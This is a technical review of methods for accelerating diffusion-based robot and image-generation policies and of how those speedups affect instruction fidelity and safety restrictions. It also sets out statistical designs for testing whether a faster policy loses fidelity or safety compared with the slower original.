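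Ziv and Sharif found two other problems. The first is that heavily distilled models overreact to small changes. When they slightly disturbed the noisy input or the weights, the SD3.5 student's prediction changed about twice as much as its teacher's, and FLUX Schnell's changed four to five times as much as FLUX Dev's. An erasure update that works well on a teacher can therefore disrupt a student. Sensitivity doesn't fully explain the problem, though, because erasure also worked less well on their own, more lightly distilled FLUX student, which was no more sensitive than its teacher.

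The other problem is that distillation distorts the concept direction. The student's prediction for a prompt already includes guidance, while distillation never directly trains its prediction without a prompt. In the example above, a student that has absorbed guidance might predict 0.9 for the prompt instead of 0.6, which would change ESD's target from 0.2 to −0.1. In the real models, the direction also rotates. Its cosine with the teacher's direction was 0.64 for the FLUX student and 0.30 for the SD3.5 student. Between FLUX Schnell and FLUX Dev, the cosine was only 0.07, so their directions were almost unrelated.

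This fits the results for UCE, which doesn't use the concept direction and lost little or no effectiveness on the two students. A result for EraseAnything fits less well. FLUX Dev and its student take the guidance scale as an input, so Ziv and Sharif could make the direction much shorter by setting the scale to 1 during erasure. EraseAnything then worked worse, with 26.3 percent of the student's images flagged instead of 16.3 percent, so a long concept direction is evidently not harmful in itself. Ziv and Sharif describe their analysis as a diagnosis, not a full causal account.

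### Repairing the fast model

DICE keeps the ESD target but changes two things about the training. ESD normally trains on inputs from the model's own sampling path, which for a model with one to four steps are mostly close to pure noise, where both problems are worst. DICE instead has the student generate an image and mixes it with noise at a level drawn uniformly from the whole range. It also penalizes any change from the student's original predictions. A more usual choice, retraining on the flow-matching target, would pull the weights away from their few-step behavior because that target doesn't match what the student learned in distillation. DICE also reduces the network's attention to the forbidden word, a technique from EraseAnything.

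Training takes about five minutes on one data-center processor and doesn't need the teacher. The SD3.5 student's image quality falls slightly, from 0.287 to 0.283 on a human-preference score. This student is safer than its teacher after ESD by the body-part detector (3.2 percent against 8.2), but less safe by the second detector, which flags 43.1 percent of its images against 38.9. These results show that much of the weakness came from erasure methods that didn't suit fast models. They don't show whether the same method can make a fast model as safe as a slow one, because nobody applied DICE to the teachers.

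### Does distillation have to lose restrictions?

Premise 2 correctly describes the usual losses, which contain no term for safety, but a student could still end up refusing either more or less often than its teacher. Distribution matching can drop a teacher's rarer behavior, so the student could always refuse a hazardous instruction that the teacher usually refuses, or never refuse one that the teacher seldom refuses.

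The training data may matter more than the loss. If the data contain no hazardous instructions, the student gets no training on the teacher's refusals. Ziv and Sharif removed images with high scores for unsafe content before training their FLUX student, and it still produced more sexual content than its teacher. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distilling language models on harmless instructions also left all three students less safe on most benchmarks than they were before.

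Developers can also build restrictions into a student. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) distilled driving policies into students that plan under explicit constraints. For the weaker of two teachers, the failure rate in the CARLA simulator fell from 24.5 to 18.0 percent. That teacher learned by reinforcement learning and isn't a multi-step sampler, so the result is about distillation in general, not the effect of removing denoising steps.

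### Whether ordinary tests would notice

Papers on faster robot policies mostly report how often the robot succeeds and how long it takes. *VLA-Rolling* (2026), which adapts the number of denoising steps, reports success, step counts, latency and action error. *SAFE-Pruner* (2026) discards image tokens to save time and, despite its name, mainly reports success, latency and computation.

A steady success rate under faster sampling is weak evidence that a policy still follows its safety restrictions. In *SafeStage* (2026), a robot benchmark that checks safety before, during and after each task, 70.8 percent of successful runs included a safety violation. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), fine-tuned versions of π0 and π0.5 had nearly equal success rates, 32.0 and 31.8 percent, but violation rates of 23.8 and 17.5 percent.

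Counting violations alone can also make an incapable policy look safe. Before fine-tuning, the policies in *MANIGUARD* succeeded in less than 2 percent of runs but appeared safe in about 80 percent. In at least half of those safe runs, the robot never engaged with any of the task's objects. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in a model that answers questions about images. The model complied with fewer harmful requests after half its weights were removed, but mainly because more of its answers were incoherent.

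### Audits of accelerated robots

No published study appears to have tested whether a robot policy still refuses hazardous instructions after step distillation or when run with fewer denoising steps. Among methods that change the number of steps, Ma and colleagues' maze planners come closest to such a test for physical constraints.

The closest audit of full robot policies concerns pruning, which speeds up a network by setting some of its weights to zero. In *Don't Run with Scissors*, Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) pruned half the weights of OpenVLA, which controls a robot arm, and NaVILA, which steers walking robots. They used two standard methods and counted episodes with collisions or other physical violations.

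| Model | Version | Success (%) | Unsafe episodes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Original | 85.2 | 33.4 |
| OpenVLA | Pruned by weight size | 0.0 | 46.4 |
| OpenVLA | Pruned by weight size and activity | 0.0 | 51.6 |
| NaVILA | Original | 43.0 | 23.0 |
| NaVILA | Pruned by weight size | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| NaVILA | Pruned by weight size and activity | 0.0 | 46.0 |

These robots no longer completed any tasks, so the extra accidents probably come from broken control rather than the loss of a separate restriction. *SafeManip* (2026) supports this reading. In every policy it tested, failed runs had about 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per safety-relevant event as successful ones. Any speedup that makes a robot fail more often is likely to make it less physically safe, even if the robot has no trained-in restrictions to lose.

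To repair a pruned network, Jabbour and colleagues compute what pruning removed from each layer, compress it into a small correction, and add this back when the network runs. In navigation, NaVILA's success rate returned to 44 percent, and its rate of unsafe episodes fell to 4 percentage points below the original model's. On a real humanoid robot, pruning caused unsafe behavior in nine of ten trials. The repair eliminated the unsafe behavior, but the success rate recovered only to 60 percent, compared with 90 percent before pruning.

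Quantization stores a network's weights at lower precision. Evidence on how it affects safety restrictions comes mostly from language models and is mixed. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which quantization sometimes weakened refusals and sometimes strengthened them. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), a quantized model still followed ordinary instructions well but complied with more prompts that asked it to deceive, a change that a test of fidelity to the user would have missed.

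### What carries over to robots

Ziv and Sharif's percentages don't apply to robots. Their models generate images from short prompts that leave almost all of the image unspecified, while a robot's observation and instruction often leave only one likely action. Erasure also differs from refusal, because an image model with a concept erased has to stop producing that concept, whereas a robot that refuses has learned to respond to a certain kind of instruction with a particular movement. The distorted concept direction should matter less for policies such as π0, which don't apply guidance to actions.

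Some of the risk carries over. In simulation, Chen, Gao and colleagues' refusal-trained π0 still completed 4 percent of hazardous tasks, mostly those where the instruction closely resembled a harmless one, such as tasks that involved handing something to a baby. A student model that copies its teacher slightly less exactly would probably fail on those cases first. *SnapFlow* and *1Step-WAM* freeze the part of the network that processes the instruction, which may preserve the policy's ability to recognize a hazard but not its ability to turn back.

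Chen, Gao and colleagues' paired tasks would directly measure whether faster sampling weakens safety restrictions. An engineer could run the refusal-trained π0 on them with ten, two and one sampling steps, and then run a distilled student on the same pairs. If hazardous completions rose while harmless ones stayed level, the speedup would have weakened the restriction, but if both fell, the robot would only have become less capable.

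## Getting more fidelity from the same computing time

An engineer who has settled on a time limit for each call still has to decide how to use it. If there is time for eight network evaluations after the images are encoded, they can go to more steps, to guidance or to extra candidates:

$$\text{evaluations per call} = \text{candidates} \times \text{steps} \times \text{predictions per step}$$

Guidance needs two predictions per step instead of one. A longer planning horizon makes each evaluation slower, and a shorter execution horizon leaves less time for each call, so both changes draw on the same computing time.

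### Saving steps for the difficult moments

In *D3P*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) first tested which moments of a task are sensitive to errors. They took a policy that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, added noise to one action per episode, and trained a network to predict the total reward that followed. In a task where a robot fits a block onto a peg, the predicted reward was 5.04 when the noise came during the grasp and 3.95 when it came during alignment. It was 7.58 and 8.56 during broad arm movements, so errors there did less harm.

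The D3P controller varies the number of denoising steps. A second network, less than one-fifteenth the size of the policy, receives the observation and the partly denoised actions and decides how many noise levels to skip next. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together. The small network's reward for a good action shrinks by a constant factor with every step. If that factor were 0.9, an action finished in three steps would keep 73 percent of its reward, and one finished in ten steps would keep 35 percent.

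Across eight simulated tasks, D3P matched or beat a ten-step policy trained on the same amount of data and ran 2.2 times as fast on average. On a real robot arm, it used eight steps for grasping, six for aligning and as few as three for simpler movements, which raised the control rate from 17.6 to 33.7 decisions per second.

These tasks have fixed goals, so the reward can't show when a request matters. That could be a problem for robots that take instructions. With three cups on a table, the robot commits to one early in its reach, and a reach is the kind of broad movement on which D3P saves steps. If the same cup was always the target in training, the small network would lose no reward by saving steps there. This is an inference that nobody has tested.

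Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Adaptive Noise Scheduling for Diffusion Policies*, set the number of denoising steps without this kind of reward. Their policy divides behavior into skills, short stretches of movement such as approaching or grasping, and learns a noise schedule for each. When the arm approaches an object, its rotation settles early in denoising and its position settles late. When it grasps, the gripper command settles first. After training, the team groups skills with similar schedules and lowers each group's step count until the error in reproducing recorded movements rises sharply.

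On six tasks that involve a lot of contact, this method cut the average number of steps from 10 to 3.7, while success fell from 64.0 to 63.3 percent. On six two-handed tasks, it averaged 5.4 steps and succeeded 63.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent at 10 steps. Giving every skill three or four steps (five or six on the two-handed tasks) did worse, so the gain comes from how the method distributes the steps. The policy infers the current skill from the robot's recent states, so it may still use the old skill's step count just after a request changes.

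### Drawing several plans and keeping the best

The Walker's controller draws several plans for each action and keeps the one closest to the request, but Dong and colleagues don't report how fidelity depends on the number of plans.

In the ideal case this is easy to calculate. If each candidate follows the request with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the judge always recognizes one that does, then $N$ candidates succeed with probability

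$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If a policy passes the post on the requested side 90 percent of the time, generating two candidates gives a 99 percent chance that at least one does. If habit has lowered that rate to 30 percent, the chance is 51 percent with two candidates and 94 percent with eight.

In practice, candidates are often far from independent. The output of many trained robot policies barely changes with the noise, so extra candidates are nearly copies of the first.

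Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026), in *Verify, Act, Distill*, measured the effect of extra candidates on SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model they deliberately left undertrained. Their judge learned to rank candidates by how close they come to the recorded actions of successful runs. The robot executed a weighted average of the candidates, with most of the weight on those the judge rated highest. Over the 40 LIBERO tasks, average success rose from 54.1 percent with one candidate to 61.8 with two, 70.7 with four, 76.4 with eight and 80.9 with sixteen.

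They then trained the policy on these choices. For each task, the robot made ten attempts with eight candidates, and they used the actions from successful attempts to train a small add-on to the network. As a control, they trained another version on its own successes with one candidate and no judge.

| Policy | Success with 1 candidate (%) | Success with 8 candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.1 | 76.4 |
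| Trained on its own successes | 63.7 | 80.8 |
| Trained on successes with the judge | 70.6 | 82.3 |

After training, sampling one candidate works as well as sampling four did before, with a quarter of the sampling computation. More than half of the 16.5-point gain also appears in the control, so the judge can account for less than half of it. With a better-trained SmolVLA, the gain was only 3 points (83.2 to 86.2 percent), and sampling eight candidates after training no longer beat sampling eight from the original policy.

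This method improves skill but probably not fidelity. Its judge receives features from two camera images and a candidate's first ten actions, but apparently not the instruction. Without the instruction, it can assess whether a movement is competent but not whether the user asked for it. Hiratsuka and colleagues also trained a separate add-on for each task, so each one learned from a single instruction, and such data tends to make a policy ignore instructions. Testing each add-on with a different instruction in the same scene would show whether it ignores the instruction. The Walker's judge avoids the first problem because it compares each plan with the request.

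### Guidance toward the instruction

Fang and colleagues developed a form of guidance for policies that fall back on a scene's usual task. Counterfactual Action Guidance samples one action chunk with the instruction and one without it, then extrapolates:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

Setting $\omega = 1$ means no guidance, and the team used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5. The chunk without the instruction can come from the same network or from a second network trained only on images. The table shows π0.5's results on LIBERO-CF, where the requested task conflicts with the model's usual behavior, along with the computation required on the real robot.

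| | No guidance | Guidance, same network | Guidance, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding rate (%) | 30.8 | 40.5 | 46.3 |
| Completes the requested task (%) | 13.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 |
| Completes the usual task (%) | 60.9 | 43.5 | 36.2 |
| Latency (ms) | 80 | 127 | 133 |
| Memory (GB) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 |

Guidance is better at stopping the wrong task than at completing the right one. With the second network, completions of the usual task fall by 24.7 points, while completions of the requested task rise by only 8.5. The method samples two full chunks, which doubles the evaluations, but latency less than doubles when they run in parallel. Linear-decodability supervision requires training, but it raised OpenWAM's grounding far more and adds no computing time afterward.

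Under this formula, guidance can fail in two ways. If the instruction doesn't change the action, the difference is zero and guidance has no effect. If habit gives −1 and the instruction gives +1, a scale of 1.5 gives +2, which overshoots the requested action. Fang and colleagues found that too much guidance makes manipulation less accurate.

Guidance can't supply a missing skill either. When a real robot had no demonstrations of the new tasks, guidance raised its success at putting a cup on a plate from 3 of 10 trials to 8 of 10, but its success at putting the cup in a basket stayed at zero. After a single basket demonstration, the robot succeeded in 2 of 10 trials without guidance and 6 of 10 with it.

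Other robot policies apply guidance at every denoising step, as the Walker does. *Habilis-β* (2026) reports that strong guidance can make movements too aggressive, and limits this by rescaling the guided velocity to the length of the velocity predicted with the instruction. Suppose the prediction is (1, 0) without the instruction and (0.8, 0.6) with it. A guidance scale of 2 gives (0.6, 1.2), which is 34 percent too long. Rescaling shortens this to about (0.45, 0.89) without changing its direction. *VQActFlow* (2026) instead guides the choice among a fixed set of movement codes, so guidance changes the probability of each code but can't extrapolate beyond the set.

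The effect of guidance also depends on what the unconditioned prediction leaves out. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) uses a null condition that replaces the images and the robot's state as well as the instruction. This requires no second encoding pass, so guidance doubles only the evaluations of the action network. But it strengthens the influence of both the scene and the instruction, and the scene is the source of the policy's habitual behavior. Guidance can strengthen the instruction's influence alone only if the unconditioned prediction keeps the images.

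Researchers disagree about how to train a network for guidance. The standard method hides the instruction in some training examples. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 this way, its grounding rate on tasks with former background objects fell from 39.3 to 9.5 percent, even with guidance. But *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that combining this training method with guidance consistently improves success rates and generalization.

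The training data may explain the difference. Liang and colleagues pretrained on about 2.5 million varied robot episodes, plus still images in which the same scene can appear with different instructions. In a small fine-tuning set where each scene has one task, hiding the instruction further trains the network to act without it. The two papers also measured different things, and overall success rates can rise without the robot overcoming a habit.

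Guidance may not be necessary at every step. *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* (2026) switches it off for the last few steps, on the grounds that once a sample is close to the requested behavior, the policy can finish it without guidance. This would also save evaluations in a sampler that makes two predictions per guided step.

### Starting from the previous plan

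Consecutive plans usually overlap, so a sampler can start from the previous plan instead of pure noise. *Real-time Iteration Scheme for Diffusion Policy* (Duan, Yin and Kragic, 2025) adapts this idea, known as a warm start, from classical control. Its controller denoises the first plan in full. After each action, it drops that action from the plan, repeats the plan's final action to fill the gap, and runs only the last few denoising steps. The table gives average scores for existing camera-based networks, used without retraining.

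| Task | Full denoising: score | Time (ms) | Warm start: score | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.89 | 1,008 | 0.86 | 36 |
| Can | 0.98 | 820 | 0.90 | 118 |
| Lift | 1.00 | 796 | 1.00 | 131 |
| Square | 0.93 | 814 | 0.80 | 134 |
| Tool hanging | 0.82 | 825 | 0.62 | 153 |
| Transport | 0.90 | 833 | 0.81 | 110 |

Duan and colleagues describe overall performance as comparable, which overstates the results for tool hanging and Square. The speedups are also relative to a very slow baseline. Chi and colleagues' ten-step shortcut already produced actions in 0.1 seconds on different hardware, so only the Push-T time is clearly better. Falcon, another method that reuses earlier actions, got much worse with fewer than six evaluations per action in Yu and colleagues' comparison.

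The paper also includes a proof that denoising shrinks any error in the starting plan, but the proof as printed doesn't establish this. It needs the factor that multiplies the error at each step to be below 1, and the printed factor is 1 plus a positive term. Errors may still shrink in practice.

Starting each plan from the previous one, called a warm start, can improve fidelity when the request stays the same, because the robot is less likely to keep switching sides on its way to the post.

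When the request has just changed, the same property may do harm. What follows is an inference, since none of these experiments changed the request during a run. Suppose the robot was going to pass the post on the left, as requested, and the user now asks for the right. From pure noise, the policy would pass on the right 90 percent of the time. A warm start mixes the old plan (−1) with fresh noise and resumes partway through sampling. For a perfect flow-matching network that takes many small steps, the share of new plans that still go left is:

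| Where sampling resumes | Plans that still follow the old request (%) |
|---|---|
| Pure noise | 10 |
| 20 percent of the way | 20 |
| Halfway | 61 |
| 80 percent of the way | more than 99.9 |

Starting halfway would delay the change by a few calls, since the plan has a 39 percent chance of switching sides at each call. A plan started at 80 percent would almost never switch. The problem should be smaller for requests on a continuous scale, because a plan for a speed of 0.5 can move a little toward 0.75 at each call.

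Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle with sudden changes in the demonstrated movement. They also had to treat the gripper separately, because its command jumps between open and closed. A new instruction can require a jump in every part of the plan.

Dong and colleagues' tracking experiment changed the Walker's targets three times in 800 time steps. Repeating it with a warm start, with the same number of denoising steps from pure noise, and with full denoising would show whether the warm start delays the response to a new request. The tester would record how long the robot takes to match each new target. The test should also include a choice between two objects, where the old plan could persist indefinitely. If the warm start is slower to respond, the controller could discard the old plan whenever the request changes, which would make one call slow.

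### Eight evaluations, three ways

Eight evaluations are enough for eight plain steps, four guided steps, or two candidates of four steps each. The example of the post shows how these options differ in two cases. In the first, the policy passes on the requested side with probability 0.9 with the instruction and 0.5 without it. In the second, the policy habitually favors the wrong side, and the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. The table gives the share of noise draws that end on the requested side, assuming a perfect network, a judge that makes no mistakes, and the Walker's guidance scale.

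| Use of the eight evaluations | Instruction usually works (%) | Habit dominates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight plain steps | 92 | 28 |
| Four guided steps | 99.9 | 60 |
| Two candidates of four steps | 99.6 | 46 |

Plain steps do worst because they mostly reproduce what the policy learned. Four plain steps would give 94 and 26 percent in the two cases, so adding four more makes little difference. The advantage of guidance depends on its scale. At the milder setting that corresponds to Fang and colleagues' 1.5, guidance reaches only 39 percent in the second case, less than two candidates reach. At the Walker's scale, some guided samples overshoot to values as high as almost 1.5, an action that no demonstration contains.

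None of these papers compares the three options on a real policy at equal cost, so the evidence for each is indirect.

*Eight plain steps* make sense when the request has several exact parts, or when the sampler itself enforces a safety limit at each step. The best evidence on multi-part requests comes from the image generator Lumina-DiMOO, which matched its prompts much less closely with four steps than with eight. Many robot policies, though, succeed about as often with four steps as with ten.

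Four guided steps suit a policy that can do the requested task but tends to do the scene's usual one. Fang and colleagues' results support this, although they didn't test guidance with fewer steps. A compromise would be six steps with guidance on only the first two, which also takes eight evaluations. In Motus the instruction took effect very early, so early guidance might be enough.

*Two candidates of four steps* are useful when samples differ and a reliable judge can compare them with the request, as for the Walker. In Hiratsuka and colleagues' experiment, a second candidate raised success by 7.7 points, but the policy was weak. Before adding one, an engineer can draw a few dozen samples for the same scene and instruction. If they are nearly identical, a second candidate wastes computing time. The result also needs a grader other than the judge that picked the plan.

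Methods that use the same number of evaluations can take different amounts of time. Guidance and extra candidates can run in parallel, so with enough hardware, either may take little longer than four plain steps, while eight plain steps have to run one after another. If the user changes the request every second or two, two separate calls of four steps may be the best use of the computing time. The controller then has to encode the images twice, but it checks for a new request twice as often.

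## How a deployer should measure the tradeoff

A faster version of a policy can keep its success rate and still respond differently to requests, so a deployer has to test the fast version against the slow one directly. *When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026) provides a good design to start from. It tested six vision-language-action models and one smaller policy, each with its usual number of denoising steps and with one. In 36 simulated comparisons, one step matched the usual number to within a small margin (3 percentage points for success rates) 23 times. The usual number was better four times, one step was better twice, and seven comparisons were inconclusive. The study didn't test whether the robot follows an instruction when the scene suggests a different task, so a deployer has to add that test to measure faithfulness.

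### The same scenes, requests and noise

A deployer should test both versions on the same object positions and requests, and start their samplers from the same noise. Otherwise, one version may happen to get more of the scenes that are hard for any policy, and will look worse than it is.

A ten-step and a one-step sampler tend to produce related actions when they start from the same noise draw. A student trained by distribution matching may turn that draw into a different action from its teacher's, so for that student only sharing the scene helps the comparison. If the two versions replan at different rates, the tester should assign each noise draw to a time in the run, because assigning draws by call number would soon give the two versions different draws at the same time.

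On a real robot, Sujit and colleagues ran the two versions as a pair, with the same starting conditions and noise, and didn't tell the experimenter which version was running. Otherwise, the experimenter's expectations could affect how they place the objects or judge a borderline result.

It also helps to run the slow version again with new noise and compare the two sets of results. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which tests language models after speedups, points out that answers often flip even when the model hasn't changed. If two runs of a slow robot policy differ in 8 percent of trials, the same rate of difference between the slow and fast versions isn't evidence that the speedup changed anything.

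### Requests that can reveal a loss

| Type of request | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The scene's usual task | Success |
| Counterfactual pair | "Pick up the leftmost scanner" and "Pick up the rightmost scanner" | Share of pairs in which the robot follows both |
| Against habit | Only the apple, where training always added the banana | Requested task completed, usual task completed |
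| Several parts | Speed, torso height and stride length together | Error in each part |
| Changed during the run | One cup, then another | Time to switch, share of runs that never switch |
| Hazardous, with a harmless twin | Power bank on the stove, power bank on the tray | Completions of each |

Ji and colleagues built 50 scenes for counterfactual pairs, with the same camera image and robot starting position for both instructions in a pair. They checked in simulation that the robot could grasp the objects and that placed objects would stay put, so that failing an impossible request wouldn't count as disobedience. They also reran trials that crashed instead of counting them as failures.

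LIBERO-CF provides requests that go against a policy's habits for one set of simulated scenes, but a deployer's policy will have its own habits. The deployer can find them by running the policy in each scene with a blank instruction, and can then test it by requesting something different from what it did.

Some test requests should call for uncommon ways of doing a task. Sujit and colleagues tested an obstacle-avoidance task with 24 valid routes. With one step, π0.5 succeeded about as often as with ten, but the number of different routes it completed over 200 runs fell from 19 to 8. The robot could take any route in this test, but if a user had asked for one of the routes that disappeared, the one-step version might not have been able to comply.

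A tester who changes requests at random moments during a run should separately count the runs in which the robot never switches to the new request. An average delay computed only from the runs that did switch would leave out the worst cases.

### Separate results for fidelity, success and violations

A combined score can hide a loss in one measure behind a gain in another. For example, a faster robot could score the same overall if it drops fewer objects but chooses the wrong one more often. For each trial, the tester should therefore record separately which object the robot went for, whether it completed the request, whether it completed the scene's usual task, and whether it broke a restriction.

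Averaging over different types of request can also hide losses. Sujit and colleagues tested π0.5 on a real robot arm and measured an average success rate of 79.0 percent with ten steps and 78.5 percent with one. But with one step, success at closing an oven fell from 87 to 74 percent, while success at opening it rose from 63 to 73 percent. Only the fall was statistically significant. Another model, FLOWER, had a higher average success rate with one step than with more steps (63.2 percent versus 59.8), but its success rate at closing the oven was 17 points lower.

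### Real latency, in a world that keeps moving

Published latencies are a poor guide to how fast a model will run on a particular robot. Ten steps of π0.5 took 80 milliseconds on the data-center card that Sujit and colleagues used, but 954 on the Jetson computer discussed earlier. Model size is a poor guide too. SmolVLA has about a seventh as many parameters as π0.5 but took 436 milliseconds on the same card, presumably because of its software. The deployer should time the whole path from camera to motor on the deployed hardware, and report the slowest 5 percent of calls as well as the average, because the robot runs out of actions during those slow calls.

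A simulator that pauses while the policy computes hides the benefit of speed. If a call takes 150 milliseconds on the deployed hardware, the simulated world should advance by 150 milliseconds before the new actions become available, even if the test computer finishes sooner.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, tested versions of π0.5 on picking a red cube off a conveyor belt. Controllers that stopped the robot to wait for each new plan succeeded in 20 percent of trials, while controllers that computed during the movement succeeded in 60 to 75 percent. The gap is large, although the controllers also differed in other ways and each setting had only 15 to 20 trials. Latency alone didn't determine success, since two methods did equally well although one was faster. Li and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how old the observation behind each action is,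 whether actions are available when the robot needs them, and how smoothly successive chunks join.

The paused test is still worth running because it isolates the change in the policy. Suppose the fast version follows 4 percent fewer requests than the slow one when the world pauses, but 6 percent more when it moves. The speedup is then worth having on this robot, but running the slow version on faster hardware might be better.

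### The whole curve, and a limit fixed beforehand

The deployer should test several step counts and plot each measure against latency. Testing only one and ten steps can miss a better setting in between, such as two steps in *Flex-π*.

Each version also needs to be tested at its own best execution horizon. Li and colleagues found that an early training checkpoint of π0.5 did best when the robot executed 5 actions per chunk, and a later one did best with 15. Using the same number for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

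Before seeing any results, the deployer should write down the largest acceptable loss, or margin, for each measure and type of request, because a margin chosen afterward can decide the outcome. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), a study of compressed code-writing models, states that its margin of 3 points was chosen after seeing the data. After a correction for testing several model sizes, two of the results had p-values of 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A slightly wider margin would have let both pass.

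The top score on a tradeoff curve is usually partly due to luck. So a deployer can choose the setting in a first round of trials, then run the final test on new scenes with new noise.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose the slow version follows 90 percent of requests, and the deployer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 87 percent at the 5 percent significance level. Without pairing, each version needs about

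$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[\,0.90\times0.10 + 0.87\times0.13\,\big]}{(0.90-0.87)^2} \approx 1{,}770$$

trials, or 3,540 in total. Larger differences need far fewer. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, puts the number for telling 60 percent from 70 percent at about 356 per policy.

Robot experiments are usually much smaller. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 papers on robot hands. Only 70 report how many trials a success rate is based on. Among the 39 that report real-robot trials per condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that with 10 trials, a success rate near 90 percent is uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way.

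Pairing reduces the number of trials needed because McNemar's test excludes pairs in which both versions succeed or both fail. The test checks whether the remaining pairs, in which exactly one version succeeds, split more unevenly than coin flips would. For π0.5 closing the oven, the reported p-value of 0.0023 corresponds to 15 pairs in which only the ten-step version succeeded and 2 in which only the one-step version did.

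If $q$ is the share of pairs that disagree and $d$ is the difference to detect, the number of pairs needed is about

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{q}+0.84\sqrt{q-d^2}\,\big)^2}{d^2}$$

| Pairs in which only one version follows the request | Pairs needed to detect a fall from 90 to 87 percent |
|---|---|
| 20.4 percent (the two outcomes are unrelated) | 1,780 |
| 10 percent | 870 |
| 5 percent | 430 |

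Pairing cuts more trials in simulation, where a tester can repeat a scene exactly. For the oven, 17 percent of pairs disagreed, compared with the 32 percent expected if the two outcomes were unrelated, so pairing roughly halved the trials needed.

All these numbers hold only if trials are independent, but repeated runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together. Ji and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole tasks as well as single runs. For the world action model LingBot-VA, they estimated a success rate of 19.2 percent in one group of trials, with a 95 percent interval from 8.8 to 31.2. If the runs had been independent, the interval would have been only about 13 to 26. New scenes and requests therefore add more information than extra runs of old ones.

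Deployers can reduce the number of trials they need. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that allows early stopping and needs up to 32 percent fewer trials. Checking an ordinary p-value every few trials and stopping when it looks significant produces too many false positives. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. Simulation alone can be badly wrong. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded at the same task in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones.

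### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Suppose a tester runs each version 20 times, and successes fall from 18 to 12. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.065. The tester could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the success rate fell by 30 percentage points. A high p-value can mean that the versions are alike or that the tester ran too few trials, and fewer trials make a high p-value more likely.

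Dong and colleagues made this mistake when they checked their human evaluators for bias. They compared men with women, and people who had AI experience with people who didn't. The p-values were 0.82 and 0.89, so they concluded that the questionnaire was unbiased. The groups may well have judged alike, but a high p-value can't establish that.

A non-inferiority test assumes that the fast version is worse by at least the margin unless the data rule this out. The tester computes a 90 percent confidence interval for the slow version's rate minus the fast version's, and the fast version passes if the upper end is below the margin. A version whose true loss equals the margin has about a 5 percent chance of passing. An equivalence test also requires that the fast version not be better by more than the margin, which a deployer usually doesn't care about.

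The real-robot results from Sujit and colleagues, who ran 400 pairs per model, show how demanding this is. The last column applies a non-inferiority test with their margin of 3 points.

| Model | Success, usual steps (%) | Success, one step (%) | 90% interval for the loss (points) | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 79.0 | 78.5 | −3.0 to 4.0 | No |
| XR-0 | 71.0 | 70.5 | −2.9 to 3.9 | No |
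| LAP | 74.2 | 70.5 | 0.7 to 6.8 | No |
| X-VLA | 29.2 | 30.5 | −3.4 to 0.9 | Yes |

For π0.5 and XR-0 the measured loss is only half a point, but the data can't rule out a loss of nearly 4 points or more. The clearest warning is LAP, where McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.0545, which many papers would report as no significant difference, although the loss could be as large as 6.8 points. Sujit and colleagues don't claim equivalence for the real robot and say that 400 pairs per model couldn't settle the question.

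X-VLA passes partly because neither version ever succeeded at two of the four tasks, so the faster version could not do worse on them. A deployer should therefore also require a minimum fidelity from the slow version. Otherwise, a policy that ignores its instructions in both versions could pass.

If the true loss is zero, a test with margin $\Delta$ needs about $(1.645+0.84)^2\,q/\Delta^2$ pairs for an 80 percent chance of passing, where $q$ is the fraction of pairs that disagree. The interval for π0.5 implies that about 18 percent of pairs disagreed, so a 3-point margin would require roughly 1,240 pairs, three times as many as the team ran. In a simulator with 5 percent disagreement, about 340 would be enough. If the fast version is really 1 point worse, the required number of pairs more than doubles.

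A deployer who requires the fast version to pass on every measure doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because a lucky result on one measure can't make up for a failure on another. But the correction is needed if the deployer tests several fast settings and accepts any that passes.

### When the mix of tasks changes the answer

Ji and colleagues gave LingBot-VA extra training to follow instructions, then tested it on the LangGap benchmark. Some trials used object positions from the extra training, and others used new positions for the same tasks.

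| | Positions used in training | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| Success at picking tasks (%) | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| Success at placing tasks (%) | 0 | 0 |
| Placing tasks as a share of trials (%) | 40.7 | 5.9 |
| Success, all trials pooled (%) | 14.8 | 24.8 |
| Success with the same mix of tasks (%) | 19.2 | 20.3 |

The pooled rates suggest that the model does 10 points better with unfamiliar positions. In fact it does about equally well at each type of task, but the first group contains far more placing tasks, at which it always fails. To correct for this, Ji and colleagues weight both groups by the share of placing tasks in the benchmark, 23.1 percent:

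$$\text{standardized rate} = 0.769 \times \text{picking rate} + 0.231 \times \text{placing rate}$$

The gap then shrinks to about 1 point.

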